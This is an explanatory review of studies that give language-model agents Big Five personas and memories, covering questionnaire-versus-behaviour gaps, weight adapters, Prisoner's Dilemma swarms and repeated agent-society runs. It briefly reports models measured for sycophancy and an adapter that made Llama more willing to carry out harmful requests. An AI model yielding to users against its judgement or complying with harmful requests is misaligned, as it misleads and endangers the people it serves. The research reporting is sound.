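Questionnaires could agree simply because a model is good at answering them. The researchers therefore had four models write social media posts with the same 2,250 combinations of trait setting and self-description, and estimated the personality expressed in the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, software built for that purpose. Questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

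The higher correlation does not make the models more consistent than people in any useful sense. The prompts for the questionnaire and the posts contained the same adjectives, whereas nobody had told the human users to display their personalities. The trait settings were also spread evenly from one extreme to the other, and a wider range of personalities raises a correlation. When set to extremely high neuroticism, Flan-PaLM filled its posts with words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous", while many anxious people post about everyday things such as meals.

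The only human data in this comparison was the published correlation. Software judged the posts, and each was a single piece of writing with no reply. Serapio-García and colleagues call for tests with several turns of dialogue.

### What the models did when they had to choose

Early signs suggested that a model's self-description could differ from its other output. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave Mixtral 8x7B a Big Five questionnaire, where it scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion. When it responded freely to a short real-life scenario, two other models rated the response 5. Role-play prompts changed both kinds of score, so a persona could affect free text too, although a written response to a scenario is still an account of what someone would do.

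In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) looked at choices instead. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from the very small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on psychology tasks whose results are related to personality in people.

| Task | What the model had to do | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones cost points | Risk-taking |
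| Word association | Match words for two social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words | Stereotyping |
| Factual questions, half with invented names added | Answer, state its confidence, then review that confidence | Calibration, and consistency between the two confidence ratings |
| Moral dilemmas | Answer, then answer again after reading a user's opposing opinion | Sycophancy, or giving way to the user |

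The researchers first ran the models without trait personas and tested whether questionnaire scores predicted performance. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases, the only result clearly above chance.

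This first result is weaker evidence than it looks. Psychologists who relate traits to behaviour compare different people, but this analysis compared repeated runs of the same model, varying the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A model whose self-rated agreeableness rises from 4.1 to 4.3 between runs has not become a more agreeable individual, so there is little reason to expect it to be more sycophantic on the second run.

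The experiment with personas is closer to what a modeller does. Han and colleagues gave the models an agreeable persona, written in three different ways, then measured agreeableness with a questionnaire and also measured sycophancy. They analysed the data in reverse, using each score to predict whether the model had the persona. For one of the prompts, the coefficient for questionnaire agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 50. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. With a persona high in self-regulation, questionnaire scores again predicted the persona (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9), but performance in the card game did not (−0.14 to 0.20).

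Across the three ways of writing the agreeable persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the largest effect was statistically significant. The persona therefore sometimes affected behaviour, but much more weakly than it affected questionnaire answers. Han and colleagues had no human participants and took the expected directions from published studies. In people, too, a trait predicts any single choice rather poorly. Settling the matter would require measuring the size of the effect when agreeable and disagreeable people face the same dilemmas under the same conditions, which nobody has done here.

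### Why a model can describe one character and act as another

If a persona describes someone as extremely cooperative, the model can answer 5 to the questionnaire statement "I value cooperation over competition" by doing little more than recognising that the description and the statement mean the same thing. Writing a social media post as that persona is nearly as easy, since the model can fill it with words that go with the adjective.

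Because the card game never mentions self-control, a model playing in character has to work out how many cards a self-controlled person would turn over. This conclusion then has to outweigh the model's default character, the helpful assistant. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng (2026) tested 53 traits in two open models and found that steering the models' activations had the largest effects on traits that the default character excludes, such as exaggeration. Two such traits could interfere with each other when combined, but pairs that included a trait of the default character never broke down.

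Han and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that training makes a model's self-description coherent without tying it to consistent behaviour. If Ruth has an agreeableness of 1, the model may call her stubborn and suspicious in every questionnaire and then have her lend Daniel the ladder again, because a helpful assistant would lend it.

The size of the gap varies. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) induced traits by changing the models' activations, without a persona in the prompt, then gave the models standard tests of ability. In 14 of 19 comparisons, performance changed in the direction that psychological research would predict. High openness beat low openness on seven of eight tests, and the results for conscientiousness matched the prediction equally often. Those two traits account for all 14 matches, so the study offers no support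 for the other three. It also measured ability rather than how agents treat one another. Still, it suggests that a trait can affect more than self-description when it is induced without a prompt, and several research groups tried alternatives to prompting in 2026.

### Training on labelled posts and dialogue

If prompts are too weak, an obvious remedy is to train the model on text by people with different personalities. Krabbe and Shi (2026) did this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* with two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into types along four either-or dimensions. Personality researchers regard it as less reliable than the Big Five. Most of the 582,000 training examples were forum posts by people who had stated their type. The rest were everyday dialogues, which the researchers labelled with types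 predicted by a classifier.

The models then played pairs of characters in three scenes: two colleagues deciding who should lead a meeting, two relief workers distributing medical supplies, and two neighbours arguing about masks in a supermarket. Three other language models read each dialogue and guessed the speakers' types. Fine-tuning made the types harder to recognise. On introversion versus extraversion, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, the judges were right about 60% of the time for the original Ministral and 45 to 46% for the tuned versions.

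No human read the dialogues for this evaluation, and the judges often disagreed. When one speaker remarked that six months earlier they would not have believed everyone would be wearing masks, two judges took this as abstract thinking and the third as attention to the practical present. Agreement on that dimension was close to zero for some models. The negative result therefore comes from one dataset and an unreliable measurement. One tuned agent ended a conversation at work with "Love you lots!", and the dataset may be much of the problem, since people write differently in forums.

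### Inferring how a person reads the situation

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that a person's consistency lies in if-then patterns. Someone may be reliably generous with friends and guarded with strangers for decades, even though their average generosity is unremarkable. On this view, a trait affects action indirectly, by influencing what the person notices in a situation.

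*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this theory into a sequence of three prompts called SPIN. In the first, the model reads a participant's profile and scores five dispositions from 0 to 1, including sensitivity to fairness and dislike of uncertainty. It also writes rules such as "betrayal risk reduces cooperation", each with a strength. In the second, the model receives these dispositions and the situation, without the profile, and scores six aspects of the person's present state, including trust and the perceived risk of exploitation. In the third, it chooses an action from only the state and the situation. For Ruth at her gate, the second prompt might produce moderate trust and a fairly high perceived risk of exploitation, and the model would then have to decide about dinner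 on that basis.

The dispositions are not the Big Five, but the design addresses the gap that Han and colleagues found, because the model has to say what the personality means in this situation before it can act. Deng and colleagues compared the results with published human data from two classic studies. One, by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, includes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which people cooperated more when they did not know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whichever it was. The other, by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, found that students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. For each published figure h and simulated figure a, the score is

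s = 1 − |a − h| / B

where B is the range of the scale. The table gives averages over both studies.

| Model | No persona | Best of four other persona prompts | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.704 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.821 |

The alternatives included life stories and a step of free reasoning before the answer, so SPIN's advantage does not come only from more text or more reasoning. Leaving out the second prompt worsened results by 0.036 to 0.055 points, more than leaving out the first did. Without the second prompt, agents also cooperated more often with a player who had already cooperated, which fits the idea that a model defaults to cooperating unless it is made to consider the situation from the character's point of view.

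The scoring is generous. A simulation in which 50% of people cooperate scores 0.8 if the true figure is 30%, and a model with no persona gets about 0.7. Both studies date from the early 1990s, so the models' training data probably covers them, although the prompts left out the results and every method had the same advantage. Most importantly, Deng and colleagues compared group figures. They did not check whether people who are sensitive to fairness act as the simulated ones do, and they say that SPIN is not a validated model of anyone's psychology.

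### Traits as changes to the weights

Baines, Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, put the Big Five into the weights themselves. For each trait they trained two adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights, one to strengthen the trait and one to weaken it. A second model wrote pairs of replies to everyday questions, one that fitted the intended character and one that did not. Training made the first kind more likely, and then continued on texts in which the model reflected on itself in character. To apply traits, the researchers add the changes to the original weights W:

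W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

Each s is a strength the modeller chooses, and a negative value reverses the trait. This strength is closer to a parameter in the classical sense than anything in a prompt. Across six models, each adapter moved its trait more or less steadily as the strength increased. Combining an adapter for high extraversion with one for low conscientiousness left both traits close to where each adapter alone had put them. At high combined strengths, the small Llama 3.1 8B began to lose general ability, while larger models were less affected.

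For a simulation that runs for many rounds, the most useful result may be that the adapter prevented drift. When Llama 3.1 8B was only prompted to be less open, its openness returned to its usual level over 15-turn conversations, but with the adapter it stayed low. The adapters also changed behaviour as well as self-description. Gemma 3 27B's responses tend to become desperate when it is given an unsolvable puzzle, and an adapter for low neuroticism reduced this. Lowering agreeableness, which the training text had defined to include altruism, made Llama more likely to carry out harmful requests. This may surprise readers who think of agreeableness as compliance.

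As a control, the researchers trained an adapter with the same procedure but used a text instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter increased how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Part of the apparent effect of a trait may therefore come from the training procedure.

Language models scored the traits in the generated text. According to its abstract, *Persona Cartography* calibrated the judge against a panel that humans had validated, which provides some human check on whether the text sounds neurotic, but not on whether neurotic people behave that way. Training may not be necessary to get traits into the weights. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* reports that a model's weights already contain parts specialised for different personas, and that small sets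 of examples are enough to identify them.

### Whether traits go together as they do in people

Each of these methods adds detail to an agent, but added detail can make agents less distinct, contrary to what modellers usually assume. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background, and measured how far apart the personas were in the model's activations. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90. They also compared the simulations with human answers about politics, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. Pairs of groups that disagreed strongly in reality did not reliably disagree in the simulation, and for GPT-4o's ratings of websites the correlation was −0.37. Most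 of the added attributes are demographic, so the result bears only indirectly on Big Five personas, but it is a reason to test whether adding trait adjectives to a long life story makes any difference.

A simulated population also needs realistic correlations between traits. In real people the Big Five are weakly correlated, so there are many anxious extraverts and disorganised but kind people, though somewhat fewer than if the traits were independent. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave three models the same combinations of traits and compared the resulting correlations with human ones. Two sets of human data matched each other at 0.558, the highest score a model could realistically reach. With identical prompts, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.432 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.056, so the correlations between traits depend on the choice of model.

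Where models do reproduce the human pattern, they may exaggerate it. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) had models predict people's scores on other psychological scales from their Big Five answers. The predicted scales were related to one another in the same way as the real ones, but more strongly. The models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals best, for a statistical reason. Suppose two scales each correlate at 0.5 with extraversion and have nothing else in common. Among people they will correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because most of what determines each score has nothing to do with extraversion. A predictor given only extraversion scores must base both predictions on them, so the predictions correlate perfectly. Each prediction may be the best available for that person, but a simulated population built from them would have no one who scores high on one scale and low on the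 other.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) located directions for 385 trait scales in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and found that their arrangement closely matched one derived from millions of human impressions of personality. When people judge what somebody is like, they tend to assume that good qualities come together. A model that has learned this arrangement has learned which traits people expect to find in the same person, and an agent built on it will tend to show those traits together.

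## How many past encounters agents remember: a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment

Personality and memory reach the model through the same prompt, so the effect of one may depend on the other. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) varied both in one simulation. A hundred agents moved about on a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. All ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, and each had numeric Big Five scores and a record of its latest encounters with each neighbour. When they lengthened that record from zero encounters to three, cooperation fell from 90% to 8%.

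### The game on the plane

The simulation builds on the social particle swarm, a model with hand-written rules in which distance on the plane represents social distance. *An Online Experimental Framework for Cooperative Relationships* (Suzuki, Ito and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. A particle cooperates if the share of cooperators among its neighbours exceeds its personal threshold. It then moves towards neighbours that give it a positive payoff and away from those that give it a negative one. Depending on the settings, the particles form stable clusters of cooperators, clusters that repeatedly form and collapse, or a scatter of isolated defectors.

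Hishiki and colleagues replaced these rules with a language model. Their plane measures 500 by 500 units, and an agent that leaves at one edge comes back at the opposite one. An agent's neighbours are all the other agents within 50 units. At each of 500 steps, the prompt gives the agent's position, total score and traits, and each neighbour's distance, direction and current choice. It also lists up to three past encounters with each neighbour, with both players' choices and the agent's payoff. The model returns a movement of up to 20 units, a choice for the next step and a reason of one or two sentences. The prompt's only stated objective is to maximise total payoff.

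Trait scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 described in the prompt as the level of a typical human. The program draws each score independently from a bell curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so most agents are fairly average on most traits.

Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors lose 1 each. When only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 2. Closer neighbours count for more. If g is the basic payoff from a neighbour and d the distance to that neighbour, an agent's payoff for the step is

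G = sum over neighbours of g / (1 + d)

In an example from the paper, a cooperating agent has a cooperator at distance 20 and a defector at distance 10. It gains 1/21, or about 0.05, from the cooperator and loses 2/11, or about 0.18, to the defector, for a net loss of 0.13. If it had defected, it would have scored 2/21 − 1/11, slightly more than zero. Defecting always adds 1/(1 + d) per neighbour, where d is the distance to that neighbour, whatever the neighbour does. But a tight cluster of cooperators scores far more than any group of defectors, because defectors lose points when they are near one another.

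The agent makes one choice for all its neighbours, so it can't cooperate with the first and punish the second, though it can move away from the second. In the paper's example, an agent with a neuroticism of 0.8 switches to defection and moves away, citing anxiety about exploitation. The cooperator at distance 20 now has a defection on record too.

### Memory with and without traits

The researchers ran ten trials for each length of memory, then three more for each with the personality section left out of the prompt.

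| Encounters remembered | Cooperation, with traits | Average neighbours | Collective state, with traits | Cooperation, without traits | Average neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | Stable clusters of cooperators | 0.962 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.75 | Clusters form and collapse | 0.834 | 7.12 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.65 | Gradual isolation | 0.750 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.48 | Scattered defectors | 0.509 | 7.12 |

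Agents placed at random on the plane would have 3.1 neighbours each on average. Agents with traits and two or three remembered encounters have fewer, so they are avoiding one another. This is sensible in a game where mutual defection harms both players.

Some of the movement was unrelated to the game. Defectors tended to drift left and cooperators towards the upper right, which the researchers attribute to the model's tendency to choose certain angles. Agents that drift in the same direction stay together, so this tendency may have helped separate cooperators from defectors.

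Traits and memory lower cooperation much more together than separately. Adding traits to agents without memory lowers it by 6 percentage points, and adding one remembered encounter to agents without traits lowers it by 13. If these effects added up, agents with both would cooperate about 77% of the time, but they cooperate only 26% of the time. Hishiki and colleagues attribute the difference to variety among agents. A few with low agreeableness or high neuroticism defect early, others remember it, and distrust spreads. Without traits, all the agents share Gemini's default tendency to cooperate, and their clusters keep re-forming even when they remember three encounters.

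Leaving out the personality section, however, removes both the differences between agents and the wording, including words like "neuroticism" that may prompt cautious choices whatever number follows them. Further trials in which every agent scores 0.5 on every trait would remove the differences but keep the wording. If cooperation with one remembered encounter stayed near 0.83, the differences would be responsible for the collapse, whereas a fall to around 0.26 would mean the wording was responsible.

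Three trials are also few for a system that swings between growth and collapse, and the published volatility figures measure swings within a trial, not differences between trials. The gap at one remembered encounter is so wide that it would probably remain with more trials. The smaller differences within the column without traits are less certain.

### Traits in agents and in people

With one remembered encounter, agents' trait scores correlated with what they did. Agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55), had more neighbours (0.21) and moved less (−0.22). Extraverted agents moved more (0.58), and neurotic agents cooperated less (−0.23). Traits given as bare numbers therefore affected choices here, whereas the personas in Han and colleagues' experiments changed questionnaire answers and hardly anything else. One reason may be that agents were told at every step to explain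 their choice in terms of their personality.

Hishiki and colleagues compare these results with the human version of the game, which Suzuki and colleagues ran with students at Nagoya University. Two groups, of 23 and 13 players, each played four sessions. Players steered a dot with the mouse and pressed a key to switch between cooperating and defecting. They saw their neighbours as coloured dots, with no record of past encounters. The average share of players cooperating ranged from 63% to 82% across sessions, and clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed. Among the agents with traits, those that remembered one encounter came closest to this pattern, but they cooperated far less than the students.

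The students' behaviour partly matches the agents' for agreeableness and extraversion. In the first group, agreeable students had more neighbours in two sessions and moved less in a third, and extraverted students moved more in one session. The behaviour does not match for neuroticism. Neurotic students in the second group switched between cooperation and defection more often, while neurotic agents switched slightly less often than others and withdrew.

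The human evidence is weak. With five measures of behaviour and seven questionnaire scores, each session gives 35 correlations, and chance alone would make about two of them significant. Suzuki and colleagues note that the groups were small, that the order of sessions may have affected the results, and that the two groups differed. Agreeableness, the trait most clearly linked to cooperation in the agents, did not correlate significantly with cooperation among the students in any of the eight sessions.

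Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled studies of personality and behaviour in economic games, a much larger body of data that gives a better idea of how strong the link between agreeableness and cooperation should be. Across 47 samples that played social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.07. Across all games, the figure was 0.12 for agreeableness and practically zero for neuroticism and extraversion. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so agreeableness accounts for half a percent of the variation in cooperation among people in social dilemmas, compared with about 30% among the agents.

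Some of this gap comes from measurement, because an agent's cooperation rate averages up to 500 choices, whereas many people in the pooled studies chose only once, and single choices are noisier. But noise alone can't easily explain a gap this wide. Neuroticism also reduces cooperation among the agents, though it has no average effect on people's generosity. The model seems to produce the behavior that the trait names suggest, which exaggerates how agreeable and neurotic people behave.

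### Why longer records reduce cooperation

Hishiki and colleagues propose that the model reads its record more negatively as the record gets longer. To test this, they collected sentences from the agents' reasons that contained words such as "memory", "past", "last" or "before". A small language model trained to recognise positive and negative sentences scored each one from −1 to +1.

| Average score | No encounters remembered | One | Two | Three |
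|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 steps | +0.60 | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| First 30 steps | +0.49 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.09 |

The researchers looked at the first 30 steps separately because agents in a population that has already collapsed have many reasons to sound negative. They conclude from the early scores that the negative reading is a property of the model. But every trial starts with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, so agents have defections on record almost from the beginning. An agent that remembers three encounters has more defections to mention than one that remembers fewer. Its sentences could become more negative because they report more bad events, even if the model reads each event the same way.

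The scores have other weaknesses as evidence. Agents with no record still used words such as "last" and "before", apparently about their current surroundings, so the steepest drop over the full 500 steps, between no remembered encounters and one, comes from comparing sentences about different things. The prompt also lists the reason last in the answer, after the movement and the choice. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it keeps to that order, the reason comes too late to influence the choice and may only justify it. An agent that has just chosen to defect will naturally write something distrustful.

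Remembering more encounters can end cooperation even when the players' decision rule stays the same. Suppose two players each defect whenever they remember the other defecting, and one of them defects once by mistake. If they remember only the last encounter, they take turns retaliating, and half of their choices are still cooperative. If they remember the last two, each defection draws two in return, the retaliations overlap, and both players defect in every encounter from the second one after the mistake.

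The problem is worse on the plane, because an agent makes one choice for all its neighbours. If 10% of past choices were defections, spread at random, an agent that remembered one encounter with each of four neighbours would remember at least one defection 34% of the time. With three encounters per neighbour, that would rise to 72%. Gemini may well not defect every time it remembers a defection, but Hishiki and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 always defected after an opponent's first defection.

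Separating the two explanations requires controlling what the records contain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Memory Curse*, using other models in a two-player game about trust. The prompt showed 80 past rounds, but the researchers replaced all except the last two with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, though less when more of the real rounds remained. The breakdown therefore depended on the defections in the record, not on its length alone. This favours the simpler explanation, though it doesn't prove that Gemini works the same way.

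Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning. As records grew longer, defensive words such as "betray" stayed about as frequent, while words such as "trust" became rarer. This change would lower a sentiment score even if the model had not become more suspicious.

### Memory in people, in theory and in other models

In people, a first remembered encounter has the opposite effect. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), Ma, Zhang and colleagues had 368 students play in groups of eight, with a random, anonymous partner in each round. The screen showed each player between zero and four of their most recent encounters with the current partner. Cooperation fell to about 10% when players saw no past encounters, but ended above 50% when they saw at least one. It was highest, at about 60%, when they saw two.

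Zero memory meant different things in the two experiments. The students without a record knew nothing about their partner, while Gemini's agents could still see what each neighbour was currently choosing. Even with no record, an agent could avoid a defector, so it had less to gain from a first memory than a student did.

Beyond two encounters, cooperation fell among the students too. Most of them cooperated when their partner had usually done so, and Ma and colleagues describe the probability that such a player cooperates with another of the same kind as

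P = (n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

Here L is the number of encounters shown and n is how often the partner cooperated in them. The researchers fitted α = 0.097 and σ = 0.300 to the groups' cooperation rates. If the partner always cooperated, P rises from 0.91 with two encounters to 0.99 with four, because a longer record of cooperation is more reassuring. If the partner defected half the time, P falls from 0.80 to 0.76, because defections weigh more than cooperation and a longer record contains more of them. So people also cooperate less when a partner's bad record is longer, but the drop is far smaller than the collapse among Gemini's agents.

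Mathematical models disagree on this question because they assume different uses of memory. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012), players on a network learn about others from their own experience and their neighbours', and societies with very limited memory can cooperate more. Hishiki and colleagues liken their own result to the trap in this model, where accumulated records of defection keep players punishing one another. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016), players can use any strategy that responds to past rounds, and longer memory creates more ways to keep cooperation stable, especially in small groups. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies strategies based on the last n rounds that sustain full cooperation even against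 an opponent who remembers more. There are therefore good rules for using a long memory, but nothing in the prompt leads a language model to adopt one.

How longer memory affects cooperation depends on the model. Hishiki and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, cooperated more with longer memory, but they removed that result pending further validation. Liu and colleagues tested seven other models in four games of up to 500 rounds, giving them records of up to 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined with longer records in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, however, remembering a single round raised every model's cooperation to at least 99%, from starting rates that ranged from 3% to 82%. Five models still cooperated every time with 80 rounds on record, whereas GPT-OSS 20B dropped to 36% with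 five rounds and 21% with 80.

Unlike Gemini's agents, who met changing opponents, these players met the same opponent throughout. They also knew that the game had about a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and they reasoned before choosing. Reasoning did not generally preserve cooperation. In the game where it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation most, with 80 rounds on record the model always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

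Memory length can also make otherwise identical agents behave differently. When Liu and colleagues paired a player that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80, using the same model for both, the player with the longer record cooperated less. With Llama 4 Scout, the difference was 28 percentage points. If Ruth saw 80 past encounters with Daniel and he saw two, she might well seem less agreeable than he did even if their trait scores were the same.

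## Exchanging personas and memories between agents

Giving an agent another agent's memories is a stronger intervention than changing how many encounters it remembers. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) copied agents from a simulation, replaced either the copies' personas or their memories with another agent's, and measured which agent each copy resembled. They also ran the same simulated society ten times, which few researchers have done with agents that talk freely.

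### One society, run ten times

The society has 50 agents, all based on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model. Each has a fixed persona from the published Nemotron-Personas collection. In Smallville, the program stored everything an agent observed, but these agents decide what to write into memory. They communicate through a public feed similar to X, private messages and group workspaces similar to Slack. Nobody gives them goals or tells them whom to contact. An agent wakes when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity, and can then read, post, reply, write to its memory or stop.

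The researchers started all ten runs from the same state and simulated about 700 hours in total. The runs differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random, which also changes when agents take their turns. Small differences can grow, since each message may enter an agent's memory and influence whom that agent contacts next. Park and colleagues ran Smallville's party only once, so nobody knows whether a second run would also have drawn five guests.

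Readers often can't tell how many runs a result comes from. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 published simulations and could not determine the number of runs for 37% of them. Only one person did the coding, so this figure is tentative.

Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the way researchers set up the simulation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds with a persona in one format and 23.0% with the same persona in another format, each averaged over 30 runs. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change of format shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so the two agents' responses to each other enlarged the effect. With a DeepSeek model, interaction reduced the effect.

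Alisch and colleagues also needed to test agents without influencing them. If Ruth answered a questionnaire about loneliness, she might record it in her memory and then discuss loneliness with Daniel. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the program therefore saved each agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings. The researchers rebuilt the agent from this copy and tested it outside the simulation, while the original continued without seeing the questions.

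### Which agents kept talking

In every run, agents contacted many others in the first hours and then kept up with only a few. The researchers counted two agents as a lasting pair after seven consecutive hours of contact, which included reading each other's posts. Pairs that had been in contact for less time had a 57% chance of losing contact in the next hour and a 4.2% chance of becoming a lasting pair. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs (6.6%) became lasting pairs.

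Some of the same pairs formed in several runs. If every pair had a 6.6% chance in each run, the number of pairs expected to last in at least four of the ten runs would be

1,225 × P(at least 4 successes in 10 tries at 0.066) = 3.5

The actual number was 23. Sociable agents explain part of the difference, because an agent with many partners will repeat some of them by chance. When the researchers shuffled partners at random but kept each agent's number of partners, they got 12.2 such pairs on average. The excess is statistically significant but amounts to about 11 pairs. Fifty-six pairs lasted in at least three runs, close to the 53 expected from shuffling.

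Agents with similar personalities, as measured by questionnaires, were no more likely to form lasting pairs, and similar persona texts made only a slight difference. By contrast, agents that chose partners from a list labelled with attributes showed strong homophily in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025).

The emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact better predicted whether they would become a lasting pair. Alisch and colleagues ran the messages through two other models and measured the activations along directions for 11 emotions and 241 traits, much like the steering vectors described earlier. They then compared how each agent differed from the population's average at the time. Pairs whose agents differed from the average strongly and in similar ways became lasting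 pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate when the comparison used emotions, and 1.30 times when it used traits. Among pairs whose agents differed from the average in dissimilar ways, the lowest rate was 0.59 times the usual one. These effects are modest, since 1.30 times the usual hourly chance of 4.2% is about 5.5%.

The researchers also tested whether first contact could predict which pairs would last in a run not used to fit the statistical model. They scored predictions by the probability that the model ranks a pair that lasted above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Similarity of personas scored 0.55 and expression at first contact scored 0.65. A model scored 0.75 when it instead used how much the two agents talked in those same two hours, how much they answered each other and how active they had been before. Adding expression to that model raised its score by only 0.001. Agents that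 express similar feelings may simply find more to reply to.

### Other models, other personas and a conference

Within the original set-up, 32 of 37 measures of the society were stable across the ten runs. A measure counted as stable if its standard deviation was less than 71% of its average, which is a lenient criterion, though most measures varied far less. The results only partly carried over to other personas and models. The table shows how often pairs with similar and strong emotions at first contact became lasting pairs, relative to the usual rate for that set-up. The figures are averages over runs, so the first differs slightly from the 1.24 above, which pools all runs.

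| Personas | Model | Runs | Relative rate | Lasting partners per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Qwen3.5 | 10 | 1.29 | 3.2 |
| PersonaHub | Qwen3.5 | 5 | 1.20 | About 5 |
| Anthology | Qwen3.5 | 5 | 1.18 | About 5 |
| Twin-2K-500, based on real people's survey answers | Qwen3.5 | 5 | 0.96 | 13 |
| Nemotron | Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 1.04 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron | GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 1.17 | 23 |
| Nemotron | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0.98 | 39 |

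Llama 4 Scout's first run gave a relative rate of 1.39, higher than the original model's average, but nine more runs brought its average down to 1.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The figures for GLM-4.5-Air and Gemini come from single runs and could be just as misleading.

So far, particular pairs have been found to re-form only in the original set-up. With Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more of the ten runs. Five runs are too few to detect the effect, which also disappeared when the researchers analysed only five of the original ten runs. With Gemini, agents stayed in touch with most of the population, so hardly any exclusive pairs existed to re-form.

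Alisch and colleagues compared the agents' network with a human one by reanalysing data from *What's in a crowd?* (2010), in which conference participants wore badges that recorded face-to-face contact. They drew groups of 50 from the 113 people in the data. The agents' network resembled the human one on several measures of who had contact with whom, but not in the structure of lasting ties. The comparison is loose because two attendees had to stand facing each other within about a metre and a half to count as in contact, whereas an agent only had to read a post. A conference timetable also keeps bringing the same people together, and the agents had no equivalent.

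### Swapping one part and keeping the other

The researchers needed a donor whose influence would be easy to recognise, so in a separate run they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They took a saved copy of an ordinary agent, kept its persona and replaced its memory with the authoritarian agent's memory from the same checkpoint. For the reverse exchange, they gave the authoritarian persona the ordinary agent's memory from a run without the authoritarian agent. They did this with 20 ordinary agents at ten checkpoints each.

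Every altered copy completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The researchers put all the measures on a common scale and computed each copy's distance from the average ordinary agent. A distance of 0 means the copy is identical to that average, and 1 is the greatest distance the authoritarian agent reached at any checkpoint.

| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
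| Ordinary | Its own | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Its own | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues conclude that an ordinary agent moves about 60% of the way to the authoritarian one whether it receives that agent's memory or its persona. Memory has a small advantage of 0.037, which appeared in 15 of the 20 pairs and was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The 60% is approximate. Ordinary agents start at 0.187, because individuals differ from the average, and measured from there the memory takes them 59% of the way and the persona 53%:

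(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.59

(0.567 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.53

The two shares can add up to more than 100% because they are based on straight-line distances. Someone who walks three kilometres east and then four north is only five kilometres from the start. If persona and memory partly affect different measures, their distances combine in the same way.

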